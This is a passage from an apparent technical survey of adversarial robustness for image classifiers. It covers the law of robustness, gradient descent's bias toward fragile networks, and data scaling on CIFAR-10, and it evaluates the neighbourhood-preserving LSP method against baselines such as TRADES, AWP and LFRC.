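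Where the fault does occur, the natural remedy is a different loss. Penalising differences between outputs at neighbouring inputs would do almost nothing, because the bad classifier's scores differ by at most $2s$ anywhere in the ball. A prior that the classes lie further apart than twice the perturbation size would help more, because convex losses are consistent again when this holds.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

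Even with a suitable loss, a network may have too few parameters to fit noisy labels without becoming very sensitive to its input. Bubeck and Sellke proved a general version of this in 2021 and called it a universal law of robustness. It concerns models that predict a number between $-1$ and 1 under squared loss, and it makes these assumptions:

- The $n$ examples are i.i.d., and the labels are noisy. Given the input, the variance of the label averages $\sigma^2>0$.
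- The model has $p$ adjustable parameters of moderate size, and its output depends smoothly on them.
- The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*: a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ rarely strays from its mean by much more than $L/\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of coordinates. Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1 satisfy this, as do points spread evenly over a sphere.

With high probability, every model in the class whose mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2-\gamma$ then has

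$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \gamma\sqrt{\frac{nD}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. No predictor can have an error below $\sigma^2$ on fresh data, so a training error below it means that the model has fitted some of the noise.

The proof is a counting argument. Write each label as $g(x_i)+z_i$, where $g$ is the true average and $z_i$ the noise. Expanding the squared error shows that a model below the noise level must satisfy, approximately,

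$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i f(x_i)\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

Isoperimetry keeps the values of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ within about $L/\sqrt D$ of their mean, so the average on the left has a standard deviation of order $L/\sqrt{nD}$. This average reaches $\gamma/2$ with probability about $e^{-c\,nD\gamma^2/L^2}$ for some constant $c$. A class with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, ignoring a logarithm in the exponent. For the average to reach $\gamma/2$ for at least one of them, $p$ must be at least of order $nD\gamma^2/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the law.

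For CIFAR-10, $nD$ is $50{,}000\times3{,}072$, or about 154 million. The square root in the formula then takes these values:

| Parameters | 50,000 images | A million more images |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 254 |
| 1 million | 12 | 57 |
| 11 million (ResNet-18) | 3.7 | 17 |
| 154 million | 1.0 | 4.6 |

A model with one parameter per image can fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about 3,072 times as many parameters. Adding images increases the number of parameters needed if the model also fits their noise.

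The table gives only the scaling. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves the law with explicit constants. With these constants, the theorem needs about 2.4 million examples to apply at $\gamma=0.1$ and 95% confidence. For Gaussian inputs and a model with 11 million parameters, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant at that sample size is at most 0.002, which is too small to be an obstacle to robustness.

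### Whether photographs obey the law

Isoperimetry is a strong assumption about images. Peter weakens it to allow heavier tails and gets the same rate, provided the model is not too large for its sample. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that the inputs are bounded and obtain a bound of $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $D$. Under that bound, about one parameter per example might be enough for a robust fit. They note that models with about a million parameters, far fewer than 154 million, can fit CIFAR-10 robustly.

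The law can also fail without the restriction on parameter size, as Bubeck and Sellke showed by constructing three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate it. But for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law without any limit on the weights, up to one logarithmic factor.

A Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure of a classifier's robustness, because rescaling the scores changes the constant without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It shows that, for a finite class of about $e^p$ classifiers with $p$ at least $n$, a classifier that overfits noisy labels has an average distance of at most order $\sqrt{p/(nD)}$, apart from a term of order $1/\sqrt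 D$. Again, $p$ must be of order $nD$ to keep that distance from shrinking as $D$ grows. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger distances and better test accuracy.

The most direct remedy is a larger model. The law covers every model in the class, so no training method, including a neighbour penalty, can make a small model both smooth and able to fit the noise. But a penalty can stop the model from fitting the noise, and then the law no longer applies. For example, if a mislabelled image has close neighbours with correct labels, fitting the wrong label increases a penalty on differences between neighbours. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong.

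A structural prior could also reduce the number of parameters needed for robustness. Von Berg and colleagues note that if images lie on a curved surface inside the space of all pixel values, the relevant $D$ may be the dimension of that surface. With 30 dimensions instead of 3,072, $nD$ for CIFAR-10 would be 1.5 million, which is less than the number of parameters in ResNet-18.

### From smoothness to robust generalisation

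The law relates smoothness to the fit on clean training data. It does not establish whether a low worst-case training loss leads to a low worst-case test loss, which Bubeck and Sellke left as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for squared loss.

Their first step is simple. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and mean squared training error $\hat R_0$, an adversary who can move inputs by $\epsilon$ changes each prediction by at most $L\epsilon$, so the worst-case training error is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\epsilon)^2$. The worst-case test error is at least $\sigma^2$, which gives

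$$\text{robust test error}-\text{robust training error}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\left(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\epsilon\right)^2.$$

Suppose $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R_0=0.09$, $L=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. The worst-case training error is then at most $0.4^2=0.16$, and the gap is at least $0.25-0.16=0.09$. A smooth model that overfits therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

More and colleagues then bound the gap from above by the richness of the class of $L$-Lipschitz functions. Both bounds can hold only if $L$ is large enough. For the whole class, the required $L$ has the same order as a second bound from Wu and colleagues, $n^{1/D}$, which holds for models of any size. That bound arises because $n$ points in a bounded region lie within about $n^{-1/D}$ of their neighbours, and a function that fits different noise at each point must be steep between them. When More and colleagues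 consider only functions whose squared robust loss averages at most $r$, the required $L$ depends on $\epsilon$ and $\sqrt{r/n}$.

This second result is weaker than it looks, because localising adds no stricter requirement in large samples. As $n$ grows, the new lower bound on $L$ approaches $(\sigma-\sqrt{\sigma^2-\gamma})/\epsilon$, which is 2 in the example, while the older bound, which applies to the same functions, keeps growing.

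Neither bound is very informative for images. With $D=3{,}072$ and $n=50{,}000$, $n^{1/D}$ is 1.004. The local bound is uninformative until its error terms fall below $\gamma$, which at $\gamma=0.1$ would take more than $20^{3072}$ examples even if the unspecified constant were 1. Neither result includes the number of parameters, as More and colleagues acknowledge, so the link between model size and robust generalisation is still missing.

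### What gradient descent prefers

A model can be large enough to fit the data smoothly without training producing a smooth fit. Peter reports a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on networks whose first layer stays at its random initial values. By their measure of sensitivity, these networks are non-robust at every size, whereas another simplified model of network training meets the law once $p$ is of order $nD$.

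Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that the same problem can arise when gradient descent trains every layer. They study two-layer networks whose hidden units each compute $\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)$, where $b$ sets a threshold. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy by enlarging its weights. Earlier work had shown that the proportions between the weights then approach a solution, or at least a stationary point, of

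$$\min_\theta \|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Gradient descent tends to find small weights for a given margin in the score, but small weights do not guarantee a large distance between the inputs and the decision boundary.

The conflict can be calculated exactly for 100 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100 and orthogonal to the others, with half of them positive. Without thresholds, the smallest-weight solution uses one hidden unit per class. The first unit sums an input's components along the directions of the 50 positive training inputs, the second does the same for the negative ones, and the score is the difference divided by 100. A positive training input has sums of 100 and 0, so its score is 1.

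Moving that input by 1 in each of the 100 directions, down in the positive ones and up in the negative ones, lowers the first total to 50, raises the second to 50, and brings the score to 0. This shift has length $\sqrt{100}=10$, and a slightly longer one in the same direction flips the prediction. That longer shift flips the prediction on every positive example, and its reverse does so on every negative one.

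A robust network for the same data has one hidden unit per example, with a threshold that keeps the unit silent unless the input extends more than 50 in that example's direction. An adversary then has to move the input by 50 to change anything important. This network needs much larger weights, mostly because of the thresholds:

| Network | Sum of squared weights | Length of perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|
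| One unit per class | 0.28 | 10 |
| One unit per example, no thresholds | 2 | 14 |
| One unit per example, with thresholds | 200 | 50 |

The theorem by Vardi and colleagues covers nearly orthogonal inputs of length $\sqrt D$. Random directions qualify when there are fewer than about $\sqrt D$ of them, ignoring logarithms. With $K$ examples split fairly evenly between the classes, every network that satisfies the first-order conditions of the minimisation fails under perturbations of order $\sqrt{D/K}$. A network with $K$ hidden units can withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt D$ on the same examples. Giving the trained network $K$ hidden units does not help, because the spare units can duplicate the others or stay at zero.

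That theorem assumes a small number of examples, but a similar failure can occur with many. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the individual points with $K$ clusters whose centres are nearly orthogonal. Gradient descent reaches a network that classifies fresh examples accurately but fails under perturbations of order $\sqrt{D/K}$, where $K$ now counts clusters. In the worked example, drawing a thousand inputs from a tight cluster around each of the 100 points would leave the preferred network almost unchanged, because the new examples largely repeat constraints that the network already satisfies.

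Both theorems concern training on clean inputs, so they offer one explanation for why ordinary ERM gives so little robustness but do not explain why adversarially trained networks fail on new images. It is also unclear how far the preference extends beyond two-layer networks and nearly orthogonal data. Von Berg and colleagues cite 2025 work in which gradient descent favours a small number of connected decision regions, which they regard as a sign of larger distances to the boundary.

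A neighbour prior helps a little in the worked example. All pairs of training inputs are the same distance apart, but the network with one unit per class gives all positive examples the same embedding, so a penalty for distorting relative distances, like LSP's, would reject it. The two networks with one unit per example both preserve the distances exactly. The one without thresholds has far smaller weights, so gradient descent with this penalty would still tend to find it, raising the tolerated perturbation only from 10 to 14. The penalty doesn't distinguish the two networks because it applies at the training inputs, where they agree, and the thresholds matter only between those inputs. Adversarial training with perturbations of length 20 would rule out both fragile networks without comparing examples, because each network fails on training examples perturbed that far.

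## How far more data has taken trained models

We cannot work out from these theorems how much robustness a real network gains from extra images, but we have measurements for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They run from Mądry and colleagues' network to the current leader on RobustBench.

| Year | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50,000 photographs | 87% | 44.0% |
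| 2020 | 50,000 photographs | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2021 | the same, plus 100 million generated images | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | the same, plus 50 million better generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | the same, plus 300 million generated images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | no new images; the network is altered after training | 93.6% | 75.3% |

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports the 70.7% and also lists the 2020 and 2021 results. All three results are for the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the 73.7%, which is for a larger network.

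About 13 of the 31 points gained since 2017 came from larger networks and better training, without extra images. Generated images then added 13.6 points with the architecture held fixed. More images and a larger network together added another three points. The last 1.6 came from MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training.

### Images from a generator

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images, and applying it repeatedly to pure noise produces a new image. Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. It generates images of a requested class, so every image comes with a label. They then trained a classifier on both the generated images and the photographs, using the TRADES loss.

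Better generated images raise robust accuracy more. The FID score, the usual measure of image quality, compares the distribution of generated images with that of real ones and is zero for a perfect match. A mid-sized network trained with a million images from an older generator (FID 3.28) reached 60.7% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues got 64.0% with the same architecture, batch size and training length, using a million images from a newer generator (FID 1.82). When they cut the newer generator's denoising from 20 steps to five, the FID rose to 35.5 and robust accuracy fell by more than five points.

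Altering existing images did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues tried five elaborate schemes for cutting, recolouring and recombining training images, and none beat ordinary cropping and flipping.

### Robust overfitting

Training for longer rarely hurts in ordinary training, but in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks early and then drops, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Rice and colleagues described this in 2020 and named it robust overfitting. The standard precaution is to measure robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the checkpoint with the highest score.

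Wang and colleagues measured how generated images change this, using a mid-sized network and 400 passes of 50,000 images each:

| Generated images available | Robust accuracy at the best checkpoint | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

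Without generated images, the best checkpoint came after 91 passes. By the end, the training loss was close to zero and robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images.

Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a common explanation is a shortage of data, which fits both these results and Schmidt and colleagues' theorem. Every run processed 20 million images, counting repeats. A network trained only on the photographs processes each one 400 times, under a fresh attack each time, and can memorise its label throughout the perturbation set. In the runs with generated images, those images made up 70% of each pass, or 14 million over the run. If a million generated images are available, each appears about 14 times, so memorising them is much harder and a rule that also works on new images lowers the loss more.

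The same arithmetic explains part of the levelling-off in the table, because a run that draws 14 million generated images cannot use 50 million. Wang and colleagues add that this network is too small to make use of so many. When they trained it for 2,400 passes with 20 million images available, it reached 67.3%, compared with 63.8% after 400 passes at the same batch size. Without generated images, doubling the training length from 400 to 800 passes lowered even the best checkpoint's score, from 54.6% to 53.1%. Extra images therefore make longer training and larger networks worthwhile.

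### A scaling law

Bartoldson and colleagues set out to predict robustness from the size of the network, the number of images and their quality. In 238 runs, they trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images with seven levels of quality. Each run used each image roughly once, so the results reflect the value of a new image.

Let $p$ be the number of weights, $n$ the number of images and $F$ their FID score. The fitted law for the test loss under attack is

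$$L=\frac{6.69}{p^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{n^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is a floor that depends only on image quality. With worse images, the floor is higher and adding images reduces the loss by less. A second fit converts the loss $L$ to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, as $1.2575-0.7496\,L$. Accuracy under this attack is usually about a percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

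For their best model, $p$ is 366 million, $n$ is 500 million (counting repeats of the 300 million distinct images) and $F$ is about 1.65. The three terms are then 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which corresponds to an accuracy of 73.6%. The measured AutoAttack accuracy was 73.71%.

From this point, doubling the number of images would add 0.8 percentage points to accuracy, and doubling the size of the network would add 0.7. Most of the remaining loss is a floor that neither more images of this quality nor a larger network would remove. With unlimited images of this quality and a network of unlimited size, accuracy would stop at about 84%. With perfect images, it would stop at about 90%.

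Getting close to that limit would take an impractical amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on this benchmark would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with perfect images, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. According to their fitted constants, the best use of that computation would be to train a network with roughly 3 trillion weights on roughly 45 trillion small images.

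The law was also useful at practical scales. It implied that Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images for the amount of computation they used. With the same amount, a network less than a third as large, trained on more images, reached 71.6%, compared with their 70.7%.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found even lower returns. Across 320 models, the best robust accuracy grew in proportion to computation to the power 0.01, so ten times the computation would raise a robust accuracy of 60% to only 61.4%. They used at most a million generated images, so their estimate mainly measures the returns from larger networks, longer training and stronger training attacks. Whether a model was trained on any generated images was among the best predictors of its robustness.

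### Why the ceiling is below 100%

A floor in a fitted curve could be an artefact of the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether people can classify the attacked images. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the team labelled both the attacked and original versions of these.

They classified about 64% of the attacked versions correctly, 25 percentage points lower than on the originals. If we assume they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the limit in the scaling law.

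The team judged 727 attacked images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original class. To count as valid, an image needed a correct label from two of four raters (three people and the AI model GPT-4) or from one person with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. For example, one picture of a horse had come to look like a dog. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% and the human estimate 96.5%.

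The theory assumes that people give an image perturbed by 8/255 its original label. By this count, the assumption fails for about 7% of the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. A plausible reason is that robust networks rely more on the features people use, so an attacker has to change those features.

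The 90% figure is rough. Only three colleagues served as raters, and the attacks targeted the network rather than them, so people might do worse against attacks designed for humans. The scaling-law limit is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, and a second formula the team fitted to the same results gives 87%. Both lines of evidence still suggest a ceiling below 100%.

### Since the 2024 forecast

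The forecast assumes the architectures, losses and attacks of 2024, and a better method could change its constants. MeanSparse has already gained 1.6 points without new images, using the architecture of Bartoldson and colleagues' best model. Under their scaling law, gaining that much through scale alone would take about four times the computation.

Progress on the RobustBench leaderboard then stopped, and when Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026, its newest model was from 2024. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports 72.0% with 50 million generated images. That is above Wang and colleagues' result with the same number of images but below the record. None of this tests the predicted plateau, which is still about 15 points away.

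Robust models also still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary models. Bunzel found that the clean accuracy of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 was on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary model and 7.6 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. The gap is larger on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the most robust model has 75.1% clean accuracy and 44.8% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 96.1% clean accuracy.

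Extra images have reduced the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a million generated images raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 91.1%. More data made robust models worse on clean inputs in problems constructed by Min and colleagues, but on CIFAR-10 it has improved both clean accuracy and robustness.

The evidence that larger models are more robust is more limited in other settings. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) examines models that search a text collection by comparing embeddings of queries and documents. Adversarial training made them more robust at every model and dataset size, and their robustness then improved smoothly with scale. It is unclear whether the same holds for conversational large language models, because an attacker can write any text instead of staying close to an original.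 For image models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success fell by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. But those attacks used random noise, masks and image corruptions, not perturbations chosen to fool the model.

### Robustness without ever more data

Wei and colleagues hoped to make models robust without needing more and more data. On CIFAR-10, adding generated images has produced the largest measured gain in robustness of any single change, although doubling the number of images now improves it by less than a point.

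However, Wang and colleagues' generated images contain no new observations of the world, because their generator learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. Treated as one learner, the generator and classifier reached 70.7%, while adversarial training on the photographs alone had reached 57.1% with the same architecture. The photographs therefore held much more usable information than adversarial training had extracted, as Wei and colleagues suspected. The improvement must come from the assumptions about images built into the generator's design and training, which act as a prior. Like self-training, this prior works within ERM.

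A generator needs enough real images to learn from. On TinyImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, images from a generator trained only on the set's own images raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. Images from a generator trained on ImageNet, the much larger collection from which TinyImageNet was drawn, raised it to 31.3%. The smaller gain may be a more realistic guide for medical imaging and other fields without a large related collection.

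Huang and colleagues instead used a diffusion model to guide the classifier's embedding, which is closer to what Wei and colleagues propose. During adversarial training, they rewarded the classifier for making its embedding of each attacked image predict the diffusion model's embedding of the original. Without generated images, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.3% to 57.7%. With a million generated images but without the reward, a slightly smaller network reached 63.4%, and adding the reward raised that to 64.1%. So far, the diffusion model has helped far more as a source of training images than as a guide for the embedding.

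## Preserving neighbourhoods in the embedding

Local structure preserving (LSP) guides the embedding with the distances between training images, which is simpler than using a diffusion model. If one image is twice as far from a second as from a third, LSP encourages the network to keep that ratio in the embedding.

### From distances to a penalty

For each training image $x_i$, the method works in four steps:

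1. Find the image's $m$ nearest neighbours in the training set. Wei and colleagues use $m=8$.
2. Divide each neighbour's distance by the sum of all eight distances, which gives eight proportions that add up to 1.
3. Do the same with the distances between the embeddings of these images.
4. Add a penalty that grows with the difference between the two lists of proportions.

Let $N_i$ be the set of neighbours, $d_{\text{in}}$ the distance in the input space and $d_{\text{emb}}$ the distance between embeddings. The proportions for neighbour $j$ are

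$$p_{ij}=\frac{d_{\text{in}}(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_{k\in N_i}d_{\text{in}}(x_i,x_k)},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{d_{\text{emb}}(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_{k\in N_i}d_{\text{emb}}(x_i,x_k)}.$$

With $\ell_i$ for the cross-entropy on example $i$, and $D$ for a measure of the difference between two lists, training minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[\ell_i+\lambda\,D(p_i,q_i)\big].$$

Suppose an image has three neighbours, A, B and C:

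| | A | B | C | Proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the input space | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Distance in a distorted embedding | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Distance in a faithful embedding | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |

If $D$ adds up the absolute differences, the distorted embedding has a penalty of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. Training will tend to move A closer and B and C farther away. The faithful embedding has no penalty, although all its distances are twice those in the input space.

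Embedding distances of 400, 600 and 1,000 would have no penalty either. Hundreds of other training images could then lie closer to $x_i$ than A does, because the formula includes only the chosen neighbours. So LSP preserves the relative distances of an image's neighbours but doesn't guarantee that they remain its nearest neighbours.

The penalty also carries little information when the neighbours are about equally far away. If the eight distances are within 10% of their mean, every proportion lies between 0.1125 and 0.1375. An embedding that puts all eight neighbours at exactly the same distance would then have almost no penalty.

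### Where the distances come from

Pixel differences are a poor measure of whether two photographs are alike. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left can change most of the pixel values, while a cat and a dog on the same lawn may differ in relatively few. Wei and colleagues therefore measure distance with MoCo, a network trained without labels to give similar embeddings to two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the same photograph, and dissimilar embeddings to copies of different photographs.

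The "input space" in LSP is the embedding of another network, MoCo, and LSP copies the local geometry of that embedding into the classifier. The knowledge in this prior comes partly from MoCo's designers, who decided which alterations leave a photograph's content unchanged. MoCo does not need to be robust, because LSP only uses it on unaltered training images.

Networks train on small random batches, which rarely contain an image's neighbours. In a batch of 128 from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each image has, on average, only 0.02 of its eight neighbours with it. LSP therefore keeps a memory bank of embeddings to compute the missing distances. The stored embeddings come from earlier versions of the network, so these distances are always slightly out of date.

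### The version for adversarial training

To combine LSP with adversarial training, Wei and colleagues compare the proportions among clean embeddings with those among attacked ones. Writing $x'_i$ for the attacked version of $x_i$, the second list becomes

$$q'_{ij}=\frac{d_{\text{emb}}(x'_i,x'_j)}{\sum_{k\in N_i}d_{\text{emb}}(x'_i,x'_k)},$$

and the penalty is $D(q_i,q'_i)$. In the example, suppose the clean embedding is the faithful one and an attack changes its distances from 4, 6 and 10 to 9, 6 and 5. The proportions are now 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so the penalty is 0.5.

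This prior takes its target from the network's own embedding of clean images, whereas the first took it from the geometry of the inputs. It assumes that an attack should not rearrange an image's neighbourhood in that embedding. This is similar to TRADES, which penalises the network when an attack changes its prediction on a single image.

An attack could still shift an image and all its neighbours by the same vector. The distances between them would not change, so the penalty would be zero even if they all crossed the decision boundary. The cross-entropy on attacked images has to prevent this. Both lists also depend on the network being trained, so training can reduce the penalty by making the clean embedding worse until it matches the attacked one.

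### Results without adversarial training

Wei and colleagues first tested LSP on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, at a perturbation limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. Accuracy with LSP was 62.53% under the CW (Carlini and Wagner) attack, which tries to raise the score of a wrong class above that of the correct one. It was 28.00% under PGD and 15.11% under AutoAttack, compared with 2.44% for the ordinary network under AutoAttack.

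Each of these scores is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so only the lowest matters. At least three quarters of the images classified correctly under CW must have been misclassified under AutoAttack. Such a large spread is unusual for adversarially trained networks. *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) reports 49.99% under PGD, 49.07% under CW and 46.77% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 at 8/255. CW is slightly stronger than PGD there, but it was much weaker than PGD against LSP.

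The most likely explanation is that CW, and to a lesser extent PGD, failed to find perturbations that exist. LSP may have made the network's scores hard for CW to exploit, or CW may have been badly tuned for this network. AutoAttack also gains from combining attacks because, as Croce and Hein note, even attacks with equal success rates can succeed on different images.

Testing with a weak attack can reverse the ranking of two methods. In the CIFAR-10 comparison in *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2023), GAIRAT, which gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary, had 59.54% accuracy under PGD, compared with 55.08% for plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, GAIRAT had 40.30% and plain adversarial training had 51.69%.

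LSP's gain under AutoAttack, from 2.44% to 15.11%, is more credible because AutoAttack includes a search that needs no gradients, so hidden gradients alone would not stop it. But nobody adapted an attack to LSP. Such an attack could, for example, try to move an image's embedding towards that of an image from another class, instead of working on the output scores. LSP only changes training, so an attacker has no extra component to get around, but a tailored attack could still reduce accuracy below 15.11%.

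The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. An L2 column in another table gives accuracies of 58.14% under CW and 15.87% under PGD, instead of 62.53% and 28.00%. If both sets of results describe the same setting, the PGD accuracies differ by 12 points, about as much as the whole improvement under AutoAttack.

Even if the 15.11% is right, this version of LSP cannot replace adversarial training. Wei and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 47.15% accuracy at 8/255. Its accuracy at 2/255 should be at least as high, more than three times LSP's, because an image classified correctly under every perturbation up to 8/255 is also classified correctly under the smaller ones. The LSP result suggests that distances between clean images hold some information about robustness, since LSP's training used no attacked images.

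### Results with adversarial training

At 8/255, the adversarial version of LSP reached 49.26% on a ResNet-18, compared with 47.15% for plain adversarial training and 48.99% for TRADES. On a larger network, LSP reached 57.21% and the baseline 56.17%. Wei and colleagues give no error bars, so we have to judge these differences by how much similar experiments vary.

*ExGrad* (2026) reports that spread for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack accuracy of 49.12 ± 0.21% on WideResNet-28-4 and 51.84 ± 0.33% on the larger WideResNet-34-10. If the 0.33 points are a standard deviation and also apply to LSP, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.47 points. LSP's lead of 0.27 points over TRADES could then easily be chance, but its lead of 2.11 points over plain adversarial training is unlikely to be. The 1.04 points on the larger network fall in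 between, at a little over two standard deviations.

Results also vary between laboratories. Liu and colleagues got 48.30% from TRADES on a ResNet-18, 0.69 points below Wei and colleagues' figure. That gap is larger than LSP's lead over TRADES. The choice of checkpoint matters even more. In the same experiments, plain adversarial training had 46.77% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint but 44.11% at the end of training. This 2.66-point drop is larger than LSP's gain over plain adversarial training, so a fair comparison requires choosing the checkpoint in the same way for both methods.

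Stronger baselines narrow the gap further. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists two methods on PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18. One averages the network's weights over training. The other, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), attacks both the weights and the images during training so the network learns to tolerate small changes to either. Neither method compares training images with one another.

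| Method | Robust accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.77% | Liu and colleagues |
| Plain adversarial training | 47.15% | Wei and colleagues |
| TRADES | 48.30% | Liu and colleagues |
| TRADES | 48.99% | Wei and colleagues |
| LSP | 49.26% | Wei and colleagues |
| Weight averaging | 49.89% | *Robust Alignment* |
| AWP | 50.09% | *Robust Alignment* |

These networks and training schedules differ, so the order of the last three rows could change in a controlled test. But a network of this size can reach 49% or 50% without a neighbour penalty.

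LSP compares more favourably on the larger network, although one baseline there is misleading. Wei and colleagues list plain adversarial training at 44.04%, which is also the AutoAttack result for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. Newer runs on WideResNet-34-10 do much better, with Mi and colleagues listing 51.69% and *ExGrad* 51.84%. Most of LSP's apparent 13-point lead over plain adversarial training therefore comes from comparing it with an old network. However, LSP's 57.21% is also above the results those two papers give for AWP, 53.90% and 53.51%. So LSP may do relatively better on large networks, unless the difference comes from other training settings.

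### Local or global structure

LSP penalises changes in an image's distances to its eight nearest neighbours. Wei and colleagues compared this local penalty with a global one, which covers distances to examples across the training set, and kept the local one. A classifier has to bring together very different pictures of the same class, such as a cat's face and a cat seen from behind, and separate a cat from a similar-looking dog. A global penalty would interfere with much of this, while a local one interferes less often because most near neighbours share a class if the distance measure is good.

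Liu and colleagues tried something close to the global alternative. Their paper came out in the same month as LSP, and their method, latent feature relation consistency (LFRC), also compares relations among clean embeddings with relations among attacked ones. For a batch of $B$ images, it computes the cosine similarity between every two clean embeddings, which gives a $B\times B$ matrix $M$, and does the same for the attacked versions to get $M'$. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The penalty is

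$$\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^B\sum_{j=1}^B e^{|M'_{ij}-M_{ij}|}.$$

With 128 images per batch and ten equally common classes, about nine in ten of these pairs have different labels. LFRC therefore mostly preserves relations between classes, and very few of its pairs are near neighbours.

LFRC's gains on ResNet-18 were smaller than LSP's. It raised plain adversarial training from 46.77% to 47.55% and TRADES from 48.30% to 49.39%. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 1.3 and 1.5 points respectively. The smaller gains fit the view that local relations are more useful, but the two methods also differ in how they measure similarity and how heavily they weight the penalty.

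LFRC improved plain adversarial training by 1.29 points at the end of training, but by only 0.78 at the best checkpoint. Part of its benefit may therefore come from reducing robust overfitting, which many regularisers can do. It also lowered the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training by about 0.9 points at the best checkpoint, as we would expect if the penalty sometimes pulled the clean embeddings towards the attacked ones instead of the reverse.

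Mi and colleagues designed their method, TRAIN, to avoid that. It trains a second network on clean images only and uses that network's embedding as the target. The penalty updates only the adversarially trained network, so attacked images can't distort the target. They argue that the two networks' embeddings are too different for one to copy the other's distances directly, so TRAIN compares relative quantities, as LSP does. TRAIN turns similarities into the probability that one image is a neighbour of another.

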